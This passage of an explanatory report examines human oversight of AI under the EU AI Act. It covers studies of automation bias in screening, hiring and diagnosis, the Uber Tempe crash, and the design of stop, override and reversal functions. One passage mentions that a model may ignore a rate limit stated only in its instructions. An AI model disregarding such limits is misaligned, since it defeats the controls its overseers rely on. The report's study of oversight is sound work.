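One likely reason the clinicians did so much better than the mammogram readers is that the clinicians and the AI tended to fail on different scans. Most clinicians, working alone, could correctly diagnose the scans that the AI got wrong. The confidence measure may also have helped.

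### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In both groups, radiologists decided which women to call back.

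Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per thousand women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per thousand). False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. Those results did not show whether the readers were also missing cancers that the AI had missed. Such cancers tend to appear before the next screening round. In the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 of them per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference is too small to show that AI support prevents such cancers, but AI support met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the control.

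MASAI compared two whole ways of working, so it didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. It does show that any automation bias did not cancel the benefit. Much of the design concerned where to direct human attention, with a second radiologist reading only the riskiest mammograms. MASAI tested one AI system in one country with a well-organised screening programme, so a hospital that simply buys the software may not see the same benefit.

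The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI support, and there was no evidence that they took longer.

### Hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the largest experiment on hiring. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

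The researchers had 528 members of the public take an addition test and play a game in which they could repay or keep a loan, then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how the chosen person had performed. A third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

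The warning made no measurable difference. People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice, and on average they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality.

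The overseers resisted the AI enough to lose the benefit of its accuracy, but they still absorbed its prejudice. Telling them to trust the AI less would not have fixed either problem.

Adding up sums is not much like a real job, and choosing between 12 pairs is much easier than checking hundreds of outputs a day. But the participants were the kind of people who would oversee a hiring tool, and follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest some reasons for the result. Those interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article on the study by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone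 is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Doctors with language models

A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

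Physicians given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

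The result bears on Article 14 of the AI Act, which asks providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. These physicians had good reason to be aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this duty as a legal requirement. It is hard to see how an authority could enforce it.

Warnings about individual cases seem to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 trained physicians received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how reliable the recommendation was. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was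 based on ratings from three other language models, so these physicians received something close to a second opinion. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving overseers independent information than for reminding them to be careful.

Good advice from a language model can help people a great deal, especially those who know less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. But access to a strong model doesn't always help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 performed well by itself, but physicians with access to it did not reason significantly better than those with only the usual resources.

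### What the experiments have in common

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

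People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended most on which was stronger to begin with. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

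This is a problem for human oversight because organisations tend to install AI where it does better than their staff. Bainbridge similarly remarked that nobody can properly monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions. If the recruitment tool really is wrong only 4% of the time, it is probably more accurate than two hurried recruiters, so letting them overrule it freely would probably make the results worse on average.

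*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger analysis by the same researchers, found the same pattern with generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People using generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain this.

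Averages like these put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that a human check must improve a system's accuracy. They don't settle whether oversight is worthwhile, because the experiments mostly count every mistake equally, while an overseer may be most valuable for preventing a few very bad outcomes. The results also varied enormously between experiments.

### What users of coding agents do

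Coding agents, which write and run software with little help, are now among the largest sources of data on oversight outside the laboratory. By default, many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of the company's agent, Claude Code, let it proceed without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission requests.

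Users may be clicking without looking, but the 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove it. A perfect overseer of the recruitment tool would approve 96% of its outputs, because 96% are correct. Interpreting the 93% requires knowing what share of requests users should have refused, which nobody has published.

Many organisations still supervise their AI agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in real use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. In another comparison the paper cites, two systems were within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

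### Why overseers fail

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on automation bias and distinguishes two kinds of mistake it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag. The planted errors in the ChatGPT trials led to errors of commission, and the unmarked mammograms led to errors of omission. Following advice and relying on flags both save effort and usually do no harm, so people who show the bias rarely notice it. Explanations of the system's output reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise they can increase it.

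Overseers' attention also fades over time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to people watching a source where little happens. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car was looking at a phone shortly before the car killed a pedestrian. Someone who reads applications has more to do, but may still read the four-hundredth file of the day less attentively than the first.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before reporting a find, which is partly sensible, as the table for the recruiters shows. The effect can also work in reverse. According to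 *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, if AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists who read the high-risk pile may unconsciously change their threshold for calling women back.

Relying on AI may weaken the skills that overseers need to catch its errors. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that pathologists who hand routine blood-cell counts to an AI will see fewer ordinary cells and may become less able to tell when the AI is wrong. Gitau offers no data, but a Polish study published in 2025 found a decline in detection among doctors performing colonoscopies. At four centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but it is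 still the clearest sign so far that skills can decline within months.

Finally, overseers reject correct outputs out of prejudice or distrust. The hiring professionals overrode good recommendations in favour of people they preferred. After frequent false alarms, people learn to ignore the system even when it is right. Training aimed only at making overseers more sceptical could make this worse.

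### Green's case against oversight policies

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safer, because they let governments use risky algorithms as long as a human oversees them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official overseeing the algorithm.

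Green wants to shift the burden to institutions without removing people and letting the algorithm decide. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process before the system went into use.

One reply is that the first flaw Green describes does not apply to all oversight. The knee-scan clinicians caught most of the AI's errors and introduced few of their own, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with less work. Whether oversight succeeds depends on the conditions, so a policy could require the conditions under which it does. Crootof and her co-authors argue roughly this, and want lawmakers to specify the human's role and to regulate the human and the machine together.

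Another reply to Green is that people make mistakes without AI too, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average they make more than people working with it. If an agency responded to Green by having its officials continue to decide without AI, some of the people it serves would get worse decisions. This reply is weaker when the system introduces a new kind of harm, such as a hidden bias that it applies to every applicant in the country.

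Defenders of oversight also say that accuracy isn't its only purpose. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report from the Berlin research institute HIIG, stresses the value of human judgement in ambiguous loan cases, where an automated assessment may not fit the applicant's circumstances. Green's argument doesn't refute this reason for oversight, or an applicant's claim to have a person consider her case, but an official who approves whatever the screen shows is not exercising judgement or considering the case.

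The second flaw is harder to answer, although the AI Act does add human oversight to other safeguards rather than replace them. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, and Article 14 does not expressly require it to measure how many errors overseers catch. The provider could sell the tool with a clear screen, a working override button and a warning about automation bias, and never find out whether recruiters reduce 40 errors a day to 20 or increase them to 64.

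## Choosing how closely people must supervise the system

The AI Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but leaves the provider to work out how close the supervision must be. A checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, is only slightly more specific. It calls for formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

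DIN's draft of the European standard on human oversight sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The alternative is to have a person approve every output (human-in-the-loop).

### What each arrangement costs and how it fails

Having a person approve every output gives people the most control and, in principle, gives each applicant a person's attention. It also takes more of the employer's staff time and makes applicants wait longer. When nearly all the outputs are right, reviewers can easily start approving them out of habit. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, states that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

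Review after the fact is usually the cheapest arrangement, and it lets reviewers take their time and look for patterns across many outputs. But the outputs have already taken effect, so it suits mistakes that people can still correct. EU law relies on it for online platforms. As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) points out, a platform may decide automatically whether a post is illegal, and the law brings in qualified staff only afterwards. Verfassungsblog asks whether this human intervention corrects much or is largely symbolic. Review that depends on complaints is especially weak in hiring, because few applicants would know they had grounds to complain.

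With alerts, people can do other work until software signals a problem, but they will miss whatever the software misses. A more sensitive alert misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. Alerts may also arrive in bunches, for instance after a faulty update. The draft standard has a clause on such overload.

Someone who watches the system continuously can catch problems that no designer thought of and step in at once. But the employer has to pay for that person's full attention during every hour of operation, and because little happens most of the time, their attention drifts, often within the half-hour Bainbridge described.

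### The reaction-time test

A person can prevent a harm only if there is time to do so:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to halt < time until the harm

The overseer's time to respond starts when she could first perceive a sign of trouble. If she is watching continuously, that sign may be the event itself. If she is waiting for an alert, it is the alert, and much of the time available to intervene may already have passed. A reviewer who reads the log every Friday may not see Monday's outputs until four days later. Requiring approval before an output takes effect avoids this problem, but the delay can itself do harm, as when a patient needs urgent treatment.

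Suppose the recruitment tool sends its own rejections, and the employer fills each job after three weeks. Weekly review passes the test, because a recruiter who finds on Friday that the tool wrongly rejected an applicant on Monday can still invite her to an interview. Weekly review would fail if the employer filled jobs within two days, because the job would be taken before the recruiter found the mistake.

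### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with one operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

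| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but it switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent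 manoeuvres.

From 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact was therefore useless, and one at 1.2 seconds would also have come too late to prevent the crash. That left continuous monitoring, which passes the test on paper. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. (This is a cautious figure. It subtracts the full stopping time, but a braking car also takes longer to reach the same spot, so a driver would really have had about a second more.)

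The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. That ranking is disputable, because the same report describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber also had reason to expect inattention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. About five months before the crash, Uber cut each car's crew from two people to one.

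Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two sets of radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing self-driving cars on public roads. The application would include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and experts would evaluate it before the state granted a permit.

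### When no person can react in time

A stop button protects no one if people can't react fast enough to use it, so the provider has to change something else. The draft standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently expect such systems.

One remedy is to let the system take protective action itself. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on while the car drove itself. Automatic braking can cause needless emergency stops, which was Uber's original worry, but the company reported no increase in false alarms at its new, lower speeds.

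Lowering the speed also gives people more time. Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car leaving the curve in Tempe would take about 6.6 seconds to reach the crash site and about 1.2 seconds to stop, so by the NTSB's method the driver would have 5.4 seconds to react instead of 1.9. An employer can similarly gain time by holding the recruitment tool's letters until the evening.

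People can also set limits before the system runs. Gaube and colleagues suggest that systems made up of many AI agents might need such limits, because overseeing them in real time may be infeasible. AESIA's general principle is that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the verification and governance it needs.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine used the Tempe crash to argue that the law should acknowledge that human oversight may not always work. It also argued that nobody should put a system into use in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. Article 14 does not acknowledge that oversight may fail. It requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system effectively. This should keep systems that people cannot effectively oversee out of use, but a provider that assesses its own product has little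 reason to conclude that it is such a system.

### Two recruiters and 1,000 applications

The recruiters have days to correct a mistake, but they are short of working hours. At seven hours each, they have 14 hours a day for 1,000 applications, or about 50 seconds per application. The European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2025), says organisations should give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". Fifty seconds is barely enough to skim a CV, let alone compare it with the job's requirements and question the tool's answer.

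The recruiters could review fewer applications and spend longer on each. If they reviewed 125 a day, they would have almost seven minutes for each. Suppose the tool marks 125 of its outputs as uncertain, and these include 25 of the day's 40 errors. If the recruiters picked 125 outputs at random instead, they would get five errors on average.

The table below again assumes that recruiters catch 60% of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct outputs they see. In reality, both rates should improve when recruiters have more time.

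| What the recruiters review | Time for each | Errors they see | Errors they catch | Errors they add | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs | 50 seconds | 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| 125 marked as uncertain | 6.7 minutes | 25 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| 125 chosen at random | 6.7 minutes | 5 | 3 | 6 | 43 |

Having recruiters review only the uncertain cases leaves fewer than half as many errors as having them review everything, even though they are no better at judging the uncertain cases. One in five of the outputs they see is wrong, instead of one in 25, so they have far fewer correct outputs to overturn by mistake. If the extra time helped them catch 80% of the errors and wrongly overturn only 3% of the correct outputs, 23 errors would remain.

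The weakness of this arrangement is that recruiters never see the 15 errors that the tool did not mark. A tool that has learned to give older applicants lower scores may report complete confidence in those scores. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, reviewing the marked cases is likely to catch no more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size. A provider that recommends this arrangement should therefore show what share of its errors the tool marks as uncertain. The workload can also jump. On a day when the tool marks 500 outputs, the recruiters have about 100 seconds for each.

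The random sample measures how often the tool is wrong, including when it is confident. It does little for that day's applicants, and at these rates it slightly increases the total number of errors. Over a five-day week, 625 randomly chosen outputs would show the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points if the reviewers judged them correctly. At the rates in the table, however, reviewers would report nine errors a day when there were really five, and six of the nine would be correct outputs. Sampled cases therefore need more careful review than any others, preferably by someone who reaches a view before seeing the tool's answer.

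The recruiters would probably make the best use of their 14 hours by spending 12 on the 125 uncertain cases, at nearly six minutes each, and two on a dozen other cases chosen at random. More than 850 applicants a day would still get no human attention. That may be acceptable if the aim is to reduce errors, but it would not satisfy an applicant who believes a person should consider her case.

### When two people must check

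The Act itself sets the level of supervision for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. In the European Commission's current text, Article 14(5) also requires these people to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The exception for police, border, migration and asylum work applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and even then the rest of Article 14 remains in force. But police and border authorities are the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. The rule would still bind, for example, a stadium that checks visitors' faces against a list of banned fans, if the law allows such checks at all.

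A second checker helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose the system produces 1,000 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms one in ten. The first confirms 100 of them. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, only 10 get past both. But the two also reject more true matches. If each confirms 90% of true matches, both confirm only 81%.

Two people looking at the same blurred photograph are unlikely to be independent in this sense. If 60 of the first checker's 100 mistakes involve a resemblance that would fool anyone, the second will make those 60 mistakes too. If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and simply agrees, all 100 mistakes get through. The same can happen when the first checker is the second one's manager, or when each assumes the other is being careful.

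The provider can prevent some of this, for example by hiding each checker's verdict until both have recorded one. The draft standard has one clause on keeping the checkers independent and another on technical means to prevent the use of unreviewed identifications. If a photograph misleads everyone, these measures don't help, and the checkers need different evidence, such as a second image or an identity document.

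### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues think oversight often needs at least three layers: *real-time* oversight of individual outputs, *systemic* oversight of results over time, and *compliance* oversight of legal and contractual duties. Systemic overseers can have the system retrained or redesigned.

In one example, software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It first transcribes the applicant's answers, but does so poorly when the sound is bad, especially if the applicant's first language is not English. Errors in the transcript can lower the score.

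In the real-time layer, a hiring manager gets a warning about poor sound or an unreliable transcript, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician in the systemic layer monitors how scores shift between groups of applicants and can stop the software. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness, and can also stop the software. People in each layer report to the others because they have different information. For instance, the manager can hear that one recording is bad, while the technician can see that non-native speakers have been scoring lower since March.

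But extra layers can make it less clear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in their hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. The hiring manager also has to fill the job quickly, which gives her a reason to accept the scores. People in all three layers largely decide for themselves when to intervene, and the example sets no level of unfairness at which somebody must stop the software. An employer adopting this model would do well to set that level in advance and name the person who must act on it.

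Uber's oversight in Tempe was weak beyond the real-time layer. The company had an operator in every car and video of the operators, which a systemic overseer could have used to find out how often they looked away from the road. But according to the NTSB, Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

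## What the built-in intervention tools must do

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. The Act lets the provider leave some of this to the deployer, but in practice these four functions are mostly the provider's job. An employer can write a procedure for calling back a rejected applicant, for example, but it can rarely add a stop function to software that another company wrote.

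The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on each of these intervention tools, according to DIN's published contents list. DIN sells the full text from €105.20, and the draft may still change. The table below instead follows the ordinary meaning of Article 14, applied to the recruitment tool, so the finished standard may set different tests.

| Function | What the overseer does | What the software needs | A test it should pass | Typical failure |
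|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves an output unused and decides some other way | Outputs that wait for a person before they take effect | A recruiter sets aside 50 outputs. No letter goes out, and no later ranking uses them | The output still counts elsewhere, for instance in a stored score |
| Override | Replaces the output with her own decision | Decisions that a person can edit and that take priority over the tool's | A recruiter changes 50 rejections to interviews. All 50 changes survive the tool's next run and reach every connected system | The next automatic update restores the tool's answer |
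| Reverse | Undoes an output that has already taken effect | A record of the earlier state and of everything the output set off | A recruiter reverses 50 week-old rejections. All 50 applicants rejoin the competition and receive a correction | The database changes, but nobody tells the applicant |
| Halt in a safe state | Stops the system without causing new harm | A stop path that works without the AI component, and a defined safe state | With the AI component frozen, the stop works within ten seconds. No more letters go out, and every application stays in the queue | The stop command goes to the program that has frozen, or letters already in the outbox go out anyway |

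Fifty successful tests in a row show with 95% confidence only that a function fails less than about 6% of the time, which is poor for a stop button. But a provider can automate such tests, and 3,000 runs without a failure would lower that limit to about one in a thousand, provided the runs resemble real use.

An override can also pass its test and still go unused. Suppose a recruiter can accept the system's rejection of an applicant with one click but has to write a reason to override it. If the reason takes two minutes to write, that is more than twice the 50 seconds she has for each application. Some extra effort may be justified, because careless overrides add errors. But if only overriding takes extra effort, the interface makes her more likely to accept the system's rejections.

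Reversal is usually the hardest function to build, because an output has consequences outside the system. Suppose a technician discovers on Friday that a faulty update has been rejecting everyone with a foreign degree since Monday. There may be up to 5,000 outputs, too many to reopen one at a time, so the software has to find every output from the faulty version and reverse the affected ones together. Restoring Monday's database would be simpler but would also erase the recruiters' own decisions from that week.

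Some outputs cannot be reversed. If another candidate has already taken the job, a correction letter gives the rejected applicant little more than an apology. This is why AESIA generally recommends human-in-the-loop arrangements for high-risk uses, despite its doubts about having people approve everything.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Engineers who design factory machines have long distinguished between ways of stopping. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, summarises the three categories in the international standard IEC 60204-1:

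- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

Cutting the power is not always the quickest or safest way to stop a machine. A circular saw keeps spinning without power, so a category 1 stop that uses the motor as a brake may protect a hand better. A machine holding up a heavy part may drop it if a category 0 stop cuts the power. A category 2 stop avoids that by leaving the power on, but the machine can then start moving again, so a person or a device must keep checking that it stays still.

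Software has rough equivalents. Killing a program immediately resembles category 0, and may interrupt a payment after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other. Letting the program finish or cancel the current step before it shuts down resembles category 1. Pausing it with its memory and connections intact resembles category 2.

The right choice for a vehicle depends on where it is. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers the traffic behind it, so pulling over is usually safer. But in San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled its cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

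A ventilator that breathes for a patient cannot safely be switched off. If its AI component fails, the safe state is probably a fixed breathing pattern and an alarm that calls a nurse. An insulin pump's safe state depends on the patient's condition at that moment. Stopping the insulin protects someone whose blood sugar is falling, but within hours it can endanger someone who depends on the pump. A designer might therefore have the pump switch to a preset background dose and alert the patient.

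The recruitment tool is easier to stop safely. It can hold all letters, keep every application and notify the recruiters. But this state is safe only for a while. If the job closes in two days and nobody reads the applications, the halted tool has in effect rejected everyone. AESIA wants every system to have a way for people to deactivate it immediately, and a continuity plan for restoring the work it was doing.

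The EU's Machinery Regulation has far more specific rules on stopping than Article 14 does. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Stop controls take priority over start controls. A machine must be able to complete a stop even if it loses power or its network connection. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time, as when the operator loses the connection. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards and does not require one where it would not reduce the risk.

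Stopping an automated system often means handing control to a person, who may not be ready to take it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, covers the process and cost of a handover and how to deal with uncertainty during it. In the Tempe crash, handing control to the operator one second before impact would have met a formal requirement to return control to a human, but it would not have saved Elaine Herzberg.

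### Limits the system cannot change

The built-in limits that *Recital 73* describes hold only if something other than the AI component enforces them. Suppose the employer wants the recruitment tool to send at most 100 rejections an hour. The model may not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions. A mail server that blocks the 101st letter enforces the limit whatever the model does, as long as the tool cannot change the server's settings. A fault that begins at midnight can then affect at most 800 applicants before the recruiters arrive at eight.

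The Machinery Regulation goes further by requiring the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Machinery that adapts its own behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

Binding the operators serves the same purpose as always letting a person override the machine, because an operator in a hurry may switch off a guard to save time. On a busy day, the recruiters might similarly want to raise the cap from 100 letters an hour to 10,000. They should always be able to stop the tool themselves, but they should need someone else's agreement to loosen a safety limit.

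A limit can also prevent a system from running without supervision. Under the Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a function that lets a supervisor receive information and alerts remotely. If this function is off, the machine must not be able to run. A recruitment tool with the same limit would stop sending letters whenever both recruiters were away.

### How overseers learn that they should intervene

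A control is useless to someone who does not know that she should use it, so oversight also requires monitoring. Engineers seem to have more tools for monitoring than for control. Almost all the practices in AAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide that matches Article 14 to engineering practice, relate to monitoring, and its example of control is editing an output by hand.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked what overseers want from an interface. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science supervised an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their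 responsibilities and a way to consult other overseers. The study examined people's needs and experiences, so its results do not show which interface would catch the most errors.

**Alerts.** A useful alert shows the overseer what has gone wrong, how long she has to act and which control to use. Deciding when to raise one is harder. Suppose an alert flags 80% of the recruitment tool's 40 daily errors and also 10% of its 960 correct outputs. The recruiters get 128 alerts a day, of which 96 are false. They may soon start dismissing them, including the 32 that flag real errors. Still, relying on alerts may be better than expecting constant vigilance. The Machinery Regulation tells manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This principle is consistent with Bainbridge's work, but Article 14 does not include it.

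**Confidence displays.** A confidence figure should be *calibrated*, which means that about 90% of the outputs marked "90% certain" are correct. It also has to be lower for the outputs that are wrong. If 96% of the recruitment tool's outputs were correct and it marked every one "96% certain", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the recruiters still wouldn't know which outputs to check.

**Explanations.** Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, and many providers will respond by adding explanations, but the evidence that these help is disappointing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant improvement in the combined performance of people and AI from explanations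 or confidence displays, although that is an average over very different designs.

The most important quality of an explanation is probably that the overseer can check it. A recruiter can verify "Rejected because the CV shows no forklift licence" in a few seconds, and if the licence is on page two, she has found an error. "Rejected because of low predicted fit" gives her nothing to check. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, a family refused public aid would learn under what conditions it would have qualified. Such an explanation can expose a bad rule, but it is only useful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer.

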